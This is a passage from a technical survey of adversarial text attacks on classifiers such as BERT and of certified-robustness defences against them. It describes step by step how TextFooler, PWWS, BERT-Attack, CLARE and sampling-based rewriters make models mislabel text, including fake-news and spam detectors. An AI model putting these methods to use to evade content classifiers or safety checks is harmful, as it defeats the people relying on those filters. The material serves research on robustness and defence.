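Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that when an attacker may change m words, finding the best choice of words and substitutes is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. A greedy search makes the one change that most raises the score of the wrong label, keeps it, and repeats.

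Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if changing an extra word w helps less when the attacker has already changed more words:

f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y) whenever Y contains all of X

If f is submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. For example, if the best choice of five words would raise the score by 10 points, greedy search would raise it by at least 6.3 points, though that might not be enough to change the label.

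Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simplified networks. The first is a convolutional network whose windows do not overlap and whose output weights are never negative. The proof for this network considers only replacements that do not lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. Its memory is a single number and its weights are positive. The recurrent classifier in their experiments had a memory of 512 numbers, and their word search was a faster variant that used gradients to pick several words at a time. The theorem helps explain why greedy attacks might work well, but it does not guarantee their experimental results.

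In the experiments, a trained paraphrasing model supplied up to 15 versions of each sentence. The attack greedily chose the versions that pushed the classifier most toward the wrong label, then swapped individual words. Against the recurrent classifier on Yelp business reviews, swapping up to 10% of the words alone succeeded on only about 5% of reviews. When the attack could first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences, the success rate rose to almost 60%.

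Much of that rise could come from changing more text rather than from changing sentence structure. In another comparison, a word-only attack could change up to 50% of the words, while the combined attack could change 20% of the words plus some of the sentences. The combined attack left the classifier with lower accuracy in five of six cases. For a convolutional detector of fake news, accuracy fell to 35.4%, compared with 70.5% under the word-only attack. The exception was the recurrent classifier on Yelp, the task with the large rise, where allowing more word swaps lowered accuracy about as much as adding paraphrase did (29.2% under the word-only attack and 30.0% under the combined one).

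### Insertions, deletions and reordering

Interval bound propagation needs a fixed number of positions, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out, so it cannot directly handle insertions or deletions. Their alternative is to compute a limit G on how far one edit can move the classifier's margin, which is the score of the predicted label minus that of the runner-up. The classifier then keeps its answer for at least

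⌊margin / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. A margin of 5 with G = 2 guarantees two edits.

Each edit here inserts, deletes or replaces a single character. On AG News, the classifier was right on 74.80% of unaltered test items. The method certified 38.80% of test items against one edit and 13.93% against two. It works for convolutional networks but does not yet extend to transformers such as BERT.

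Randomised deletion works with transformers as well. The classifier labels many copies of a text, each with a random selection of words missing, and takes a vote. Suppose an attacker has changed r words and the procedure deletes each word with probability p. With probability pʳ, all the changed words disappear, and the remaining words could equally have come from the original. For a choice between two labels, the formula in *RS-Del* (2023) then guarantees the answer for up to

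r = ⌊ log(1.5 − μ) / log p ⌋

edits, where μ is the winning label's share of the vote. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, r is 5. Since the procedure estimates μ from a sample, the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence, such as 95%.

*CERT-ED* (2024) applies this approach to text classification, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improves it by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts. With RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, which average 231 words, the basic version of *AdaptDel* guaranteed that the answer would stay the same after up to 2.86 word edits on average. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.0%, compared with 93.5% without the deletions. For spam detection on emails of similar length, a tuned version's guarantee covered an average of 12.35 edits. For predicting the number of stars in a Yelp review, the basic version's guarantee covered an average of just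 under one edit.

The Turkey rewrite is four word edits from its original, so changing the voice of one sentence in a film review could take more edits than the average guarantee covers. The number of edits a guarantee can usefully cover is also limited, because edit distance ignores meaning. If a single edit changes a review's correct label, a classifier certified against one edit on that review gives both versions the same label and must be wrong about one of them. Larger guarantees may be suitable for spam detection, because a few edits rarely turn spam into legitimate email. Huang and colleagues call edit distance "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

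*Text-CRS* (2023) covers reordering, insertion and deletion as well as synonym substitution, treating them as combinations of moving word embeddings to new positions and changing the embeddings themselves. Huang and colleagues object that guarantees stated in terms of embeddings typically fail to cover any given number of edits. Guarantees for newer targets are still limited to edits. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, counts the tokens that an attacker replaces.

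### How close certificates come to paraphrase

*NLP Verification* (2024) tries to certify meaning more directly. It embeds a sentence and altered versions of it, draws a geometric shape around the embeddings, and verifies that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside. The proof covers infinitely many points, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the shape, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside. The paper calls this mismatch the embedding gap and measures how many unseen variants the verified shapes contain.

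*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) certifies stability under paraphrase for a finite list of edits declared in advance, which can include a change between active and passive voice. The certificate covers the embeddings that search systems use to find documents, not a classifier's labels. It is useful only if meaning-preserving edits move the embedding less than meaning-changing ones do. In tests, this held for only 20–30% of short queries but for 98–100% of long paragraphs. The proof assumes that the listed edits preserve meaning.

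*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measures how robust classifiers that check chatbot replies are to paraphrase, but does not try to prove that they are robust. A language model paraphrases a reply, a second model discards the paraphrases that change the meaning, and the classifier should give all the rest the same label as the original. The paraphrases can include changes of sentence structure that the certificates do not cover, but the result applies only to the paraphrases the model wrote.

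## Synonym substitution and why its sentences often read badly

Most synonym-substitution attacks find the words that a classifier relies on most and replace them one at a time until the label changes. Newer attacks are usually compared with TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019. TextFooler often succeeds, but many of its sentences are awkward, and some no longer mean the same thing as the originals. From 2020, several attacks took their substitutes from a masked language model instead. Their sentences read more smoothly, but a substitute can fit the sentence and still reverse its meaning.

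### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is a black-box attack that reads the classifier's confidence scores. It first deletes each word w from the text X in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls:

importance of w = P(correct label | X) − P(correct label | X without w)

If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability, which moves the word up the ranking. It removes stopwords from the ranking because changing them tends to break the grammar. It then takes the most important word and goes through these steps:

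1. Find the word's 50 nearest neighbours in the synonym-oriented embeddings that Alzantot and colleagues had used, and keep those with a cosine of at least 0.7.
2. Discard any neighbour that is a different part of speech, such as a noun offered for a verb.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if the similarity score from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) is too low.
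4. Submit the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, return the one most similar to the original text and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the version that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and move on to the next word in the ranking.

If no candidate lowers the probability, TextFooler leaves the word as it was. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the label.

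Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "a warm and funny film with a sharp script" a 0.94 probability of being positive. Deleting "funny" lowers this to 0.71, deleting "warm" to 0.79 and deleting "sharp" to 0.82, while deleting "film" or "script" makes almost no difference. TextFooler therefore tries to replace "funny" first. The part-of-speech check rules out the noun "humour", the similarity check rules out "strange", and three candidates remain. The table gives an invented probability of "positive" for each candidate, with the earlier swaps already in place.

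| Word | Candidates | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| funny | amusing 0.91, comical 0.83, droll 0.70 | droll |
| warm | toasty 0.64, hot 0.58 | hot |
| sharp | keen 0.53, acute 0.47, steep 0.42 | acute |

Both "acute" and "steep" push the probability below 0.5. TextFooler picks "acute" because that version has the higher similarity score, even though "steep" lowers the probability further. The result is "a hot and droll film with a acute script", which the classifier labels negative. Each new word is a fair synonym of the old one in some other sentence, but here "hot" loses the sense of kindness, and scripts are not usually called "acute". The article is also wrong because TextFooler never changes "a" to "an".

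The attack used 18 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and eight for the candidates. Real attacks test many more candidates. Jin and colleagues report an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words.

Their results against BERT classifiers, in percent except for text length, were:

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
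|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence film reviews | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| Yelp business reviews | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 |

Older networks did even worse. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to zero after the attack changed only 3.5% of the words. Fake news detection held up best because the attack could easily make the classifier label a real article fake, but had much more trouble making it label a fake article real.

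Most of the drop in accuracy comes from how the attack ranks words to choose which ones to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on AG News fell only to 80.8%, compared with 12.5% under the full attack.

### Synonyms from a dictionary

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its substitutes from WordNet, a large database that groups English words by meaning. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, also changed how an attack decides which word to replace first. TextFooler ranks words before it has looked at any substitutes, so it may start with an important word that has no useful synonym. PWWS finds the most damaging synonym for every word first. It then scores each word by

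score of word i = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

where ΔPᵢ is how far the best synonym lowers the correct label's probability. Sᵢ is the word's saliency, or how far the probability falls when an "unknown word" marker takes its place. The softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, in proportion to e raised to each saliency.

PWWS gives saliency only a mild weight. Suppose "funny" has a saliency of 0.23 and its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.10, while "script" has a saliency of 0.02 and its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.15. Their scores are in the ratio 0.10 × e^0.23 to 0.15 × e^0.02, or about 0.126 to 0.153, so PWWS replaces "script" first even though "funny" is far more important to the classifier.

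On IMDB, PWWS cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% by changing 3.8% of the words. Ranking by saliency alone cut accuracy to a similar level, 9.6%, but changed 14.4% of the words. PWWS was less effective on AG News, where it left a convolutional network with 56.7% accuracy, while TextFooler left a similar network with 1.5%. Part of the gap may come from the number of candidates, since a dictionary lists few synonyms for many words and TextFooler can choose from up to 50 neighbours.

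Choosing synonyms from a dictionary does not guarantee that a sentence keeps its meaning. In one IMDB review, PWWS changed "funny" to "laughable", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative. WordNet lists the two as synonyms, but "laughable" is usually an insult. PWWS also replaces each name of a person, place or organisation with the most common name of the same type that never appears in texts with the correct label. Ren and colleagues consider this a slight change in meaning, but it turns a news story about one company into a story about another. The algorithm does not check whether the whole sentence stays similar to the original. The version in TextAttack adds only rules against changing stopwords and changing the same word twice.

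### Why the swaps read badly

The search concentrates on the words that carry the most meaning. A classifier that sorts reviews by sentiment depends on words of praise and criticism, and one that sorts news by topic depends heavily on nouns. In AG News, 64% of the replacements made by CLARE, a later attack described below, were nouns and only 7% were verbs. Readers easily notice a clumsy substitute for one of these words because it affects the sentence's topic or what the sentence says about that topic.

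The search also tends to favour rare words. A classifier learns from its training reviews that "hilarious" goes with praise, but "uproarious" probably appears in them much less often. Replacing the first with the second, as PWWS did in one review, is therefore close to deleting the word. This especially helps TextFooler, which first picks out the words whose deletion hurts the classifier most. A common synonym such as "funny" would usually read better, but the classifier has learned which kind of review it tends to appear in.

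Static synonym lists ignore the rest of the sentence. TextFooler looks up the same neighbours for "day" wherever the word occurs. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person relaxing "on his day off" ended up relaxing "on his nowadays off". The same problem arises whenever a word has several senses. Jin and colleagues found that their attack had replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another. Both verbs can mean "give evidence", but "shows" doesn't mean that here, and "testify" also has the wrong ending.

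TextFooler's own checks miss many of these errors. The part-of-speech check fails when a word can be either a noun or a verb, which is how "a man with headphones is biking" became "a man with headphones is motorcycle". The sentence encoder catches some bad candidates. In a sentence about a film's computer-animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" when it ran without the encoder, and with "affective" when it ran with it, which is closer but still wrong.

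Small errors add up because the attack chooses almost every swap for its effect on the classifier. TextFooler picks the version most similar to the original text only at the last swap, when the label changes. It never restores a word, even if a later swap has made the earlier one unnecessary. TextFooler makes roughly nine swaps in an average news item. If each had a 95% chance of preserving the meaning, independently of the others, all nine would preserve it only 63% of the time. An attack limited to one word avoids this accumulation, although its substitute may still be bad.

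Choosing the substitutes that most lower the classifier's confidence also favours words that shift the meaning a little. If a review calls a restaurant "great", a perfect synonym may leave the confidence unchanged, while "decent" rightly lowers it because the praise is weaker. Several such swaps can turn an enthusiastic review into a lukewarm one.

### How much fluency is lost

Xu and Veeramachaneni attacked a BERT classifier on AG News and found that 48% of TextFooler's adversarial examples had more than five times the perplexity of the original. For a 43-word text, a fivefold rise makes the whole text about 10³⁰ times less probable under the language model. If nine words were swapped, each swap made the text about 2,200 times less probable on average, counting its effect on the words that follow.

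A separate test on AG News supports this. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured an average perplexity of 331.3 for TextFooler's successful examples, compared with 62.8 for the original inputs. An automatic checker also counted an average of 1.43 new grammatical errors per example.

In the same experiment, the researchers added a GPT-2 filter to TextFooler that kept only the substitutes that best suited the sentence. Average perplexity fell from 331.3 to 144.6, but the success rate also fell, from 56.1% to 23.1%. More than half of TextFooler's successes had depended on substitutes that a small language model could identify as poor choices.

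Perplexity depends on the language model that computes it. Wang and colleagues compared TextFooler's sentences with those of their own attack, which generates whole new sentences. TextFooler's had more than twice the perplexity under two language models (1,854 against 730, and 1,805 against 869), but slightly lower perplexity under a third, which was trained on news (337 against 359). A comparison between two attacks is therefore more convincing when it holds under several language models.

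High perplexity could also reveal an attack. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, argued that synonym substitution is harder to detect than other attacks because the altered text contains no misspellings and keeps its syntax. That is true for a spelling checker, but Xu and Veeramachaneni point out that a detector could look for the jump in perplexity. However, the defender sees only the altered text and so cannot compute the ratio of its perplexity to the original's, and some unaltered texts also have high perplexity.

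A defender can still look for individual words that stand out. The 2022 revision of Xu and Veeramachaneni's paper tested a filter that removes words that make a sentence unusually hard for a language model to predict. On AG News, with the strict similarity cut-off of 0.95, the filter lowered TextFooler's success rate from 16.8% to 6.2%. CLARE's success rate with the filter was 5.6%, so attacks that choose more fluent substitutes can also depend on hard-to-predict words.

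### Substitutes that fit the sentence

Three attacks published in 2020 use a masked language model to propose words, so the candidates depend on the sentence. They differ in whether they give the model the word being replaced and whether they can change the length of the text.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT to attack another that has been trained as a classifier. It ranks words by how far the correct label's probability falls when it masks each one, but it leaves the original word visible when it looks for substitutes. Given only "I like the ___", BERT would be as likely to suggest "dog" as "cat", but its suggestions tend to stay closer to the original meaning when "cat" is visible. Leaving the words visible also saves time, because a single pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. Against a BERT classifier on AG News, the attack changed 15.4%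 of the words and reduced accuracy to 10.6%, slightly better than TextFooler on both measures.

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word to be replaced and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions for the gap. It discards replacements that are a different part of speech and any rewritten sentence whose USE similarity to the original is below 0.8. BAE can also insert a new word next to an important one, which goes beyond synonym substitution but leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

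BAE is much more effective when it can insert words as well as replace them. On single-sentence film reviews, its replacements alone reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 44.1%, while TextFooler reduced it to 30.7%. When BAE could either replace or insert a word, accuracy fell to 20.3%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that replacements from BERT work poorly against a BERT classifier because the two share an origin. The evidence for this is thin. When Li, Zhang and colleagues later tried different models as the source of substitutes against a BERT classifier, BERT's success rate was 78.4%, less than one percentage point below RoBERTa's.

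CLARE, introduced by Li, Zhang and colleagues, can replace or insert a word, and it adds a third kind of change, merging two neighbouring words into one. Merging is limited to noun phrases, such as "cybersecurity chief" becoming "administrator". CLARE tries all three changes at every position and accepts only words that get a high enough probability from a compact version of RoBERTa and keep the USE similarity above a cut-off. It then applies the changes, at most one per position, starting with those that most lower the correct label's probability. Because it scores the new words themselves, it avoids editing an important word that has no effective substitute.

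The next table compares the attacks that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested on AG News. The original texts had an average perplexity of 62.8.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Perplexity | New grammatical errors | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1 | 23.3 | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 23.1 | 21.9 | 144.6 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4 | 7.9 | 90.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
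| CLARE | 79.1 | 6.1 | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

CLARE's low perplexity is fair evidence of fluency, because its search did not use GPT-2, the model that computed the perplexities. The filtered TextFooler's perplexity was much higher, even though the same kind of model chose its words and scored them. The similarity scores are less informative, because CLARE and TextFooler both select candidates with USE.

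TextFooler changed the review "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while the replacement-only version of BAE changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Human readers also rated BAE's sentences as more natural than TextFooler's.

CLARE still has the same tradeoff between fluency and success. When its developers removed the requirement that RoBERTa assign a substitute a high probability, the success rate on AG News rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled, to 162.8, and similarity fell to 0.61. Removing the similarity requirement instead raised the success rate only to 82.4% and left perplexity almost unchanged.

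### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

Opposites often fit the same gap in a sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may propose "bad" in place of "good". *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a real case from a film review, in which BERT-Attack changed a film that "rivals the top japanese animations" into one that rivals "the bottom" ones. The new sentence is grammatical, but its meaning has changed, so the classifier may well be right to change its answer.

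TextFooler is less likely to replace a word with its opposite, because its synonym-oriented embeddings keep pairs such as "top" and "bottom" apart. BERT does not separate opposites this way, so BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when it attacks sentiment classifiers. The dictionary covers only the pairs it lists, and the BERT-Attack paper acknowledges that candidates can still be antonyms or unrelated words.

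Similarity scores, which Morris fooled with antonyms, are not reliable either. BAE's combined version, which replaces a word and then inserts another beside it, had higher USE similarity scores than replacement alone, but readers found its sentences less natural and identified the original sentiment less often. Garg and Ramakrishnan took this as evidence that USE scores are a poor measure of whether an adversarial example keeps its meaning.

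Less obvious changes of meaning are also common. In a news item about a plan to deliver "live television" to mobile phones, CLARE changed the phrase to "cable television". The item still belongs under Science/Technology, so the classifier's new answer, Business, is probably wrong, but the facts have changed. In natural language inference, a change of this size can alter the correct label. In one of CLARE's examples, a girl tries a spell and "nothing happened". The attack changed this to "nothing unexpected happened", which could mean the spell worked as planned.

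Masked models can also choose words from the wrong subject area. BAE changed "the performances are immaculate" in a film review to "the finances are immaculate". Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's training on general text. They trained a masked model further on texts from a similar domain, and on pairs of sentences with some words replaced by synonyms or antonyms, to teach it to tell synonyms from antonyms. On single-sentence film reviews, their attack succeeded against BERT 65.4% of the time and changed 11.8% of the words. TextFooler succeeded 63.4% of the time and changed 20.8%, while BERT-Attack succeeded 55.4% of the time and changed 12.2%.

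The new model only partly fixed the two examples. It replaced "top" with "high", which avoids the reversal but gives "the high japanese animations". It replaced "performances" with "script", a word that fits a film review, but the result is "the script are immaculate".

### Speed, few edits and long texts

In one timing comparison, synonym substitution took 0.45 seconds per text, while a sentence-rewriting attack took 15.8 seconds. A rewriting attack typically has to generate and check many versions of a whole sentence. TextFooler, a synonym-substitution attack, changes a word only a limited number of times and stops as soon as it succeeds. The number of queries it makes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

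Attacking long texts still takes longer. Li, Ma and colleagues measured 42.4 seconds per IMDB review for TextFooler and 16.0 for BERT-Attack, which runs its language model only once per text and does not need a sentence encoder during the search. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues took 2,582 seconds, or about 43 minutes. Speed also matters for defence, since adversarial training may need thousands of altered texts. Jin and colleagues found that BERT became somewhat harder to attack after training on TextFooler's examples.

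The attacks also change only a small part of a long text. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words in an average IMDB review, or about 13 out of 215. BERT-Attack changed 1.1% of the words in the news articles, or about 10 out of 885, and cut the classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5%. Li, Ma and colleagues infer that classifiers, unlike people, often judge a long text by a handful of words.

With so few edits, most long reviews probably keep their sentiment. Jin and colleagues gave the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT to two other classifiers, which labelled 84.1% and 85.1% of them correctly, compared with 89.2% and 89.8% of ordinary reviews. If the swaps had reversed the sentiment of many reviews, the other classifiers should have made many more errors. Accuracy fell further in natural language inference, where the altered sentences averaged only eight words. Two other classifiers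 labelled 58.2% and 54.6% of BERT's adversarial examples correctly, compared with 84.3% and 86.5% of ordinary ones. Either the meaning changed more often in these short sentences or the three classifiers shared more weaknesses.

Synonym substitution compares best with rewriting on long texts. Xu and Veeramachaneni's rewriting attack had a higher success rate on four of seven datasets, but word-level attacks were stronger on the long reviews from Yelp and IMDB. A long review has many words an attacker can try replacing, and a few bad swaps barely change its average perplexity. In an eight-word headline, the same few swaps would replace much of the text.

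## Rewriting by repeated resampling, compared with synonym substitution

A program can rewrite a whole sentence with a masked language model by repeatedly hiding one position and filling it with a word drawn from the model's predictions. Researchers at MIT built three attacks based on this idea between 2020 and 2022. The first keeps every word it draws, the second can reject a change, and the third also restores original words that did not need changing. They often beat TextFooler on automatic measures, but many of the published rewrites change facts, and the third attack is hard to distinguish from word substitution.

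### Redrawing a sentence one position at a time

Xu and colleagues called their 2020 attack RewritingSampler. It starts from the original sentence x and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a position at random and mask it.
2. Use BERT to compute a probability for each of the roughly 30,000 entries in its vocabulary, given the rest of the current sentence.
3. Multiply each probability by a weight that depends on how close the whole sentence would stay to x in meaning.
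4. Draw one entry at random, in proportion to these products, and put it in the gap.

This is a form of Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time and holds the others fixed. The weight for a candidate word z is

weight(z) = exp( −κ · max(0, σ − cos(R(u with z), R(x))) )

where u is the current sentence and R is the sum of its word embeddings without stopwords, as in the paper's threat model. A candidate that keeps the cosine at or above the target σ has weight 1. Below the target, the weight falls at a rate set by κ, which was 1,000 in the experiments. A cosine just 0.001 below the target therefore multiplies a candidate's chances by 0.37, and a cosine 0.01 below it by 0.000045.

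The table works through one draw for "EU puts Turkey on track for ___ membership", with a target of 0.98. The numbers are invented, and the rest of the vocabulary is left out.

| Candidate | BERT's probability | Cosine with the original | Weight | Product | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | 0.40 | 0.981 | 1 | 0.40 | 98% |
| permanent | 0.05 | 0.978 | 0.135 | 0.0068 | 2% |
| NATO | 0.30 | 0.975 | 0.0067 | 0.0020 | under 1% |

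BERT alone would draw "NATO" almost as often as "full". The weight makes "NATO" very unlikely if the embeddings separate the two as well as they do here. Each comparison is with the original sentence, so small changes cannot add up unnoticed, as they can in TextFooler's released program.

BERT's vocabulary contains pieces of words, while the embeddings (GloVe) cover 400,000 whole words. Joining the pieces and looking up the words for 30,000 candidate sentences at every step would be slow. Xu and colleagues therefore trained an embedding for each piece, so that "hyper" and "parameter" add up to roughly the embedding of "hyperparameter". The program can then sum the embeddings at the unchanged positions once and add each candidate piece's embedding to the total.

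Each step replaces what stands in a position, so the number of word pieces never changes. The Turkey headline became active within its original eight positions. The sampler also may not delete the last occurrence of a name, which limits the order of the changes. One permitted route is:

1. Turkey is **Turkey** on track for EU membership
2. **EU** is Turkey on track for EU membership
3. EU **puts** Turkey on track for EU membership
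4. EU puts Turkey on track for **full** membership

TextFooler could not take this route, and RewritingSampler would rarely take it one word at a time, since the first two sentences are nonsense and BERT gives such words a low probability. RewritingSampler can therefore also mask several positions in one step. According to the paper, this is because neighbouring words constrain each other. If the sampler masks only the "i" in "i am", BERT will probably choose "i" again.

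The sampler draws words without using the classifier's output, so the push towards an error comes from the language model. Xu and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT for each label, on the dataset without that label's texts. To rewrite a World story, the attack uses a model trained on business, sports and technology news, which favours the vocabulary of those topics. This requires labelled texts, which TextFooler does not need. The rewrite may also change the story's topic, in which case the classifier's new label is correct.

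For each AG News item, the attack made up to 50 rewrites with a target of 0.98. If none fooled the classifier, it made 50 more with a target of 0.95. This takes fewer classifier queries than the 357 that TextFooler averaged on the same dataset, but the sampler runs BERT for every word it redraws. One graphics card ran about three passes per second over a sentence of 50 word pieces, so 100 passes would take about half a minute. The computation per pass grows with the cube of the text's length. An average IMDB review has 305 word pieces and an average news item 54, so a pass over the review takes about 180 times as much computation. On the long Yelp and IMDB reviews, the attack ran only three passes per round.

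### Results under a common filter

After both attacks finished, Xu and colleagues discarded every misclassified text whose perplexity was too high or whose summed embedding was too far from the original's. The table shows BERT classifiers' percentage accuracy after each attack, so lower means a stronger attack. SNLI and MNLI are natural language inference datasets, where the attacker rewrites the second sentence of each pair.

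| Texts | TextFooler, strict filter | RewritingSampler, strict filter | TextFooler, looser filter | RewritingSampler, looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 84.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 60.1 | 60.7 | 38.7 | 26.9 |
| Yelp business reviews | 49.1 | 23.5 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 26.7 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| SNLI | 78.4 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 40.8 |
| MNLI (matched test set) | 64.6 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 24.2 |

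Under the strict filter, TextFooler's success rate on the single-sentence film reviews was 0.6 percentage points higher than the rewriting attack's, although the paper's abstract reports that the rewriting attack did better on all six datasets.

On AG News, TextFooler's adversarial examples were closer to their originals than RewritingSampler's were, even by the summed embeddings that RewritingSampler optimises, but they had higher perplexity. This is reasonable evidence that RewritingSampler's rewrites were more fluent, because the sampler drew its words from BERT and the filter computed perplexity with a different model, GPT-2. The comparison still favours RewritingSampler, however, because Xu and colleagues applied the filter only after TextFooler had stopped at its first misclassified text.

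Masking more words at once strengthened the attack only under the looser filter. Masking one position at a time, which rewrote the least, left accuracy on AG News at 76.8% under the strict filter and 55.6% under the looser one. Masking blocks of five left it at 81.5% and 49.3%. Xu and colleagues explain that it is hard to change a sentence a great deal and still keep the similarity of 0.95 that the strict filter requires.

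### What the rewrites changed

The paper prints about twenty of its adversarial examples. Some are good paraphrases, but many report different events from their originals. These five are shortened:

| Original | Rewrite | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Czech phone operators fined a total of $1.7 million for breaching competition rules | Fined an average of $3.2 billion over banking rules | Science/Technology → World |
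| Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer each received compensation of $901,667 | Both received dividends of "$495,80" | Science/Technology → Business |
| A 15-month ban on live cattle exports to the US | A 20-year ban on British beef imports around the world | Business → World |
| Japanese baseball players will strike if a merger of two teams goes ahead | Players go on strike for the first time in two years | Sports → World |
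| A mystery "becomes simply a monster chase film" | It "becomes quite a monster chase film" | Negative → positive |

The classifier is clearly wrong about the baseball story, which is still about sport even though the facts have changed. The Gates and Ballmer item is less clear, since a story about executives' pay could have counted as Business from the start. In the last example the classifier is arguably right, because "simply" is dismissive and "quite a" is admiring. Another film review described "a perfectly rendered period piece", and the rewrite dropped "perfectly". The best of the published film review rewrites changed "a well-done film of a self-reflexive, philosophical nature" to "a well-made film of a self-reflexive but philosophical nature". The review is still favourable, but the classifier labelled it negative.

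This method can easily corrupt numbers. Words such as "million" and "billion" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are close and swapping them barely changes the sum of the embeddings. BERT can also rarely infer an amount of money from the rest of the sentence. The rule about names gives little protection, because it only requires a name to remain somewhere in the text. The headline "Sox lose Kapler to Japan" became "Sox take Katum to Japan", while the player's real name stayed in the sentence below.

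The language models trained without examples of the correct label probably caused some of the other changes. In one technology item, the heading "Viruses keep on growing" became "Guaranteed investing?", almost nothing else changed, and the classifier switched its label to Business. The model that wrote the new heading had been trained on business news but on none of the dataset's technology news. The fixed length also seems to have led the sampler to fill unneeded positions with punctuation. Several rewrites end in two or three full stops, and one begins "Football . : Bolton cited on spitting charge".

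Many of the altered news stories keep their topic and so still count as adversarial examples, but changed details matter more in natural language inference. RewritingSampler's largest gains over TextFooler under the strict filter were on inference, and they are the least trustworthy in the table because the similarity limits there were also lower than for the other datasets (0.90 and 0.80 instead of 0.95 and 0.90).

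### Turning some changes down

RewritingSampler keeps every word it draws, so a bad draw stays until the sampler happens to mask that position again. An earlier attack, MHA, could refuse a change. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, based it on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method from 1950s physics that moves at random between possible states but spends most of its time in those with high scores. If x is the current sentence and x′ a proposed change to it, then

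probability of accepting x′ = min{ 1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)] }

Here π(x) is the score, and g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The g terms correct for changes that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. MHA's score multiplies the probability a language model assigns to the sentence by the probability the classifier assigns to a wrong label. Each proposal replaces, inserts or deletes one word.

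MHA's black-box version accepted 17.9% of its proposals on IMDB reviews and 9.7% on SNLI. Against an older neural network on SNLI, it succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. MHA's examples also had less than half the perplexity (358.8 versus 834.1). On IMDB, both attacks succeeded 98.7% of the time, and MHA's perplexity was only slightly lower.

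MHA's score does not include whether a rewrite preserves meaning, and some of its examples change the meaning. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth. The second, "a male has a device near his mouth", follows from it. MHA changed the second sentence to "a man has a device near his car", and the classifier's answer changed from entailment to neutral. This counted as a successful attack, although neutral is the correct answer for the new sentence.

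The second MIT attack is the one that Xu and Veeramachaneni published in April 2021, with its combined score for fluency, similarity and misclassification. In simplified form, the score is

C(u) = −a · (excess perplexity) − b · (shortfall in similarity) − c · (lead of the correct label)

where a, b and c are weights. A sentence that escapes all three penalties scores 0, the maximum. The attack always accepts a change that raises the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score with probability

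exp( C(new) − C(old) )

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule with π = exp(C) and without the g terms. If a change lowers the score from −1.2 to −1.9, the difference is −0.7 and exp(−0.7) is about 0.50, so the attack accepts the change about half the time. It accepts a change that lowers the score by 2 about 14% of the time, and one that lowers it by 5 less than 1% of the time.

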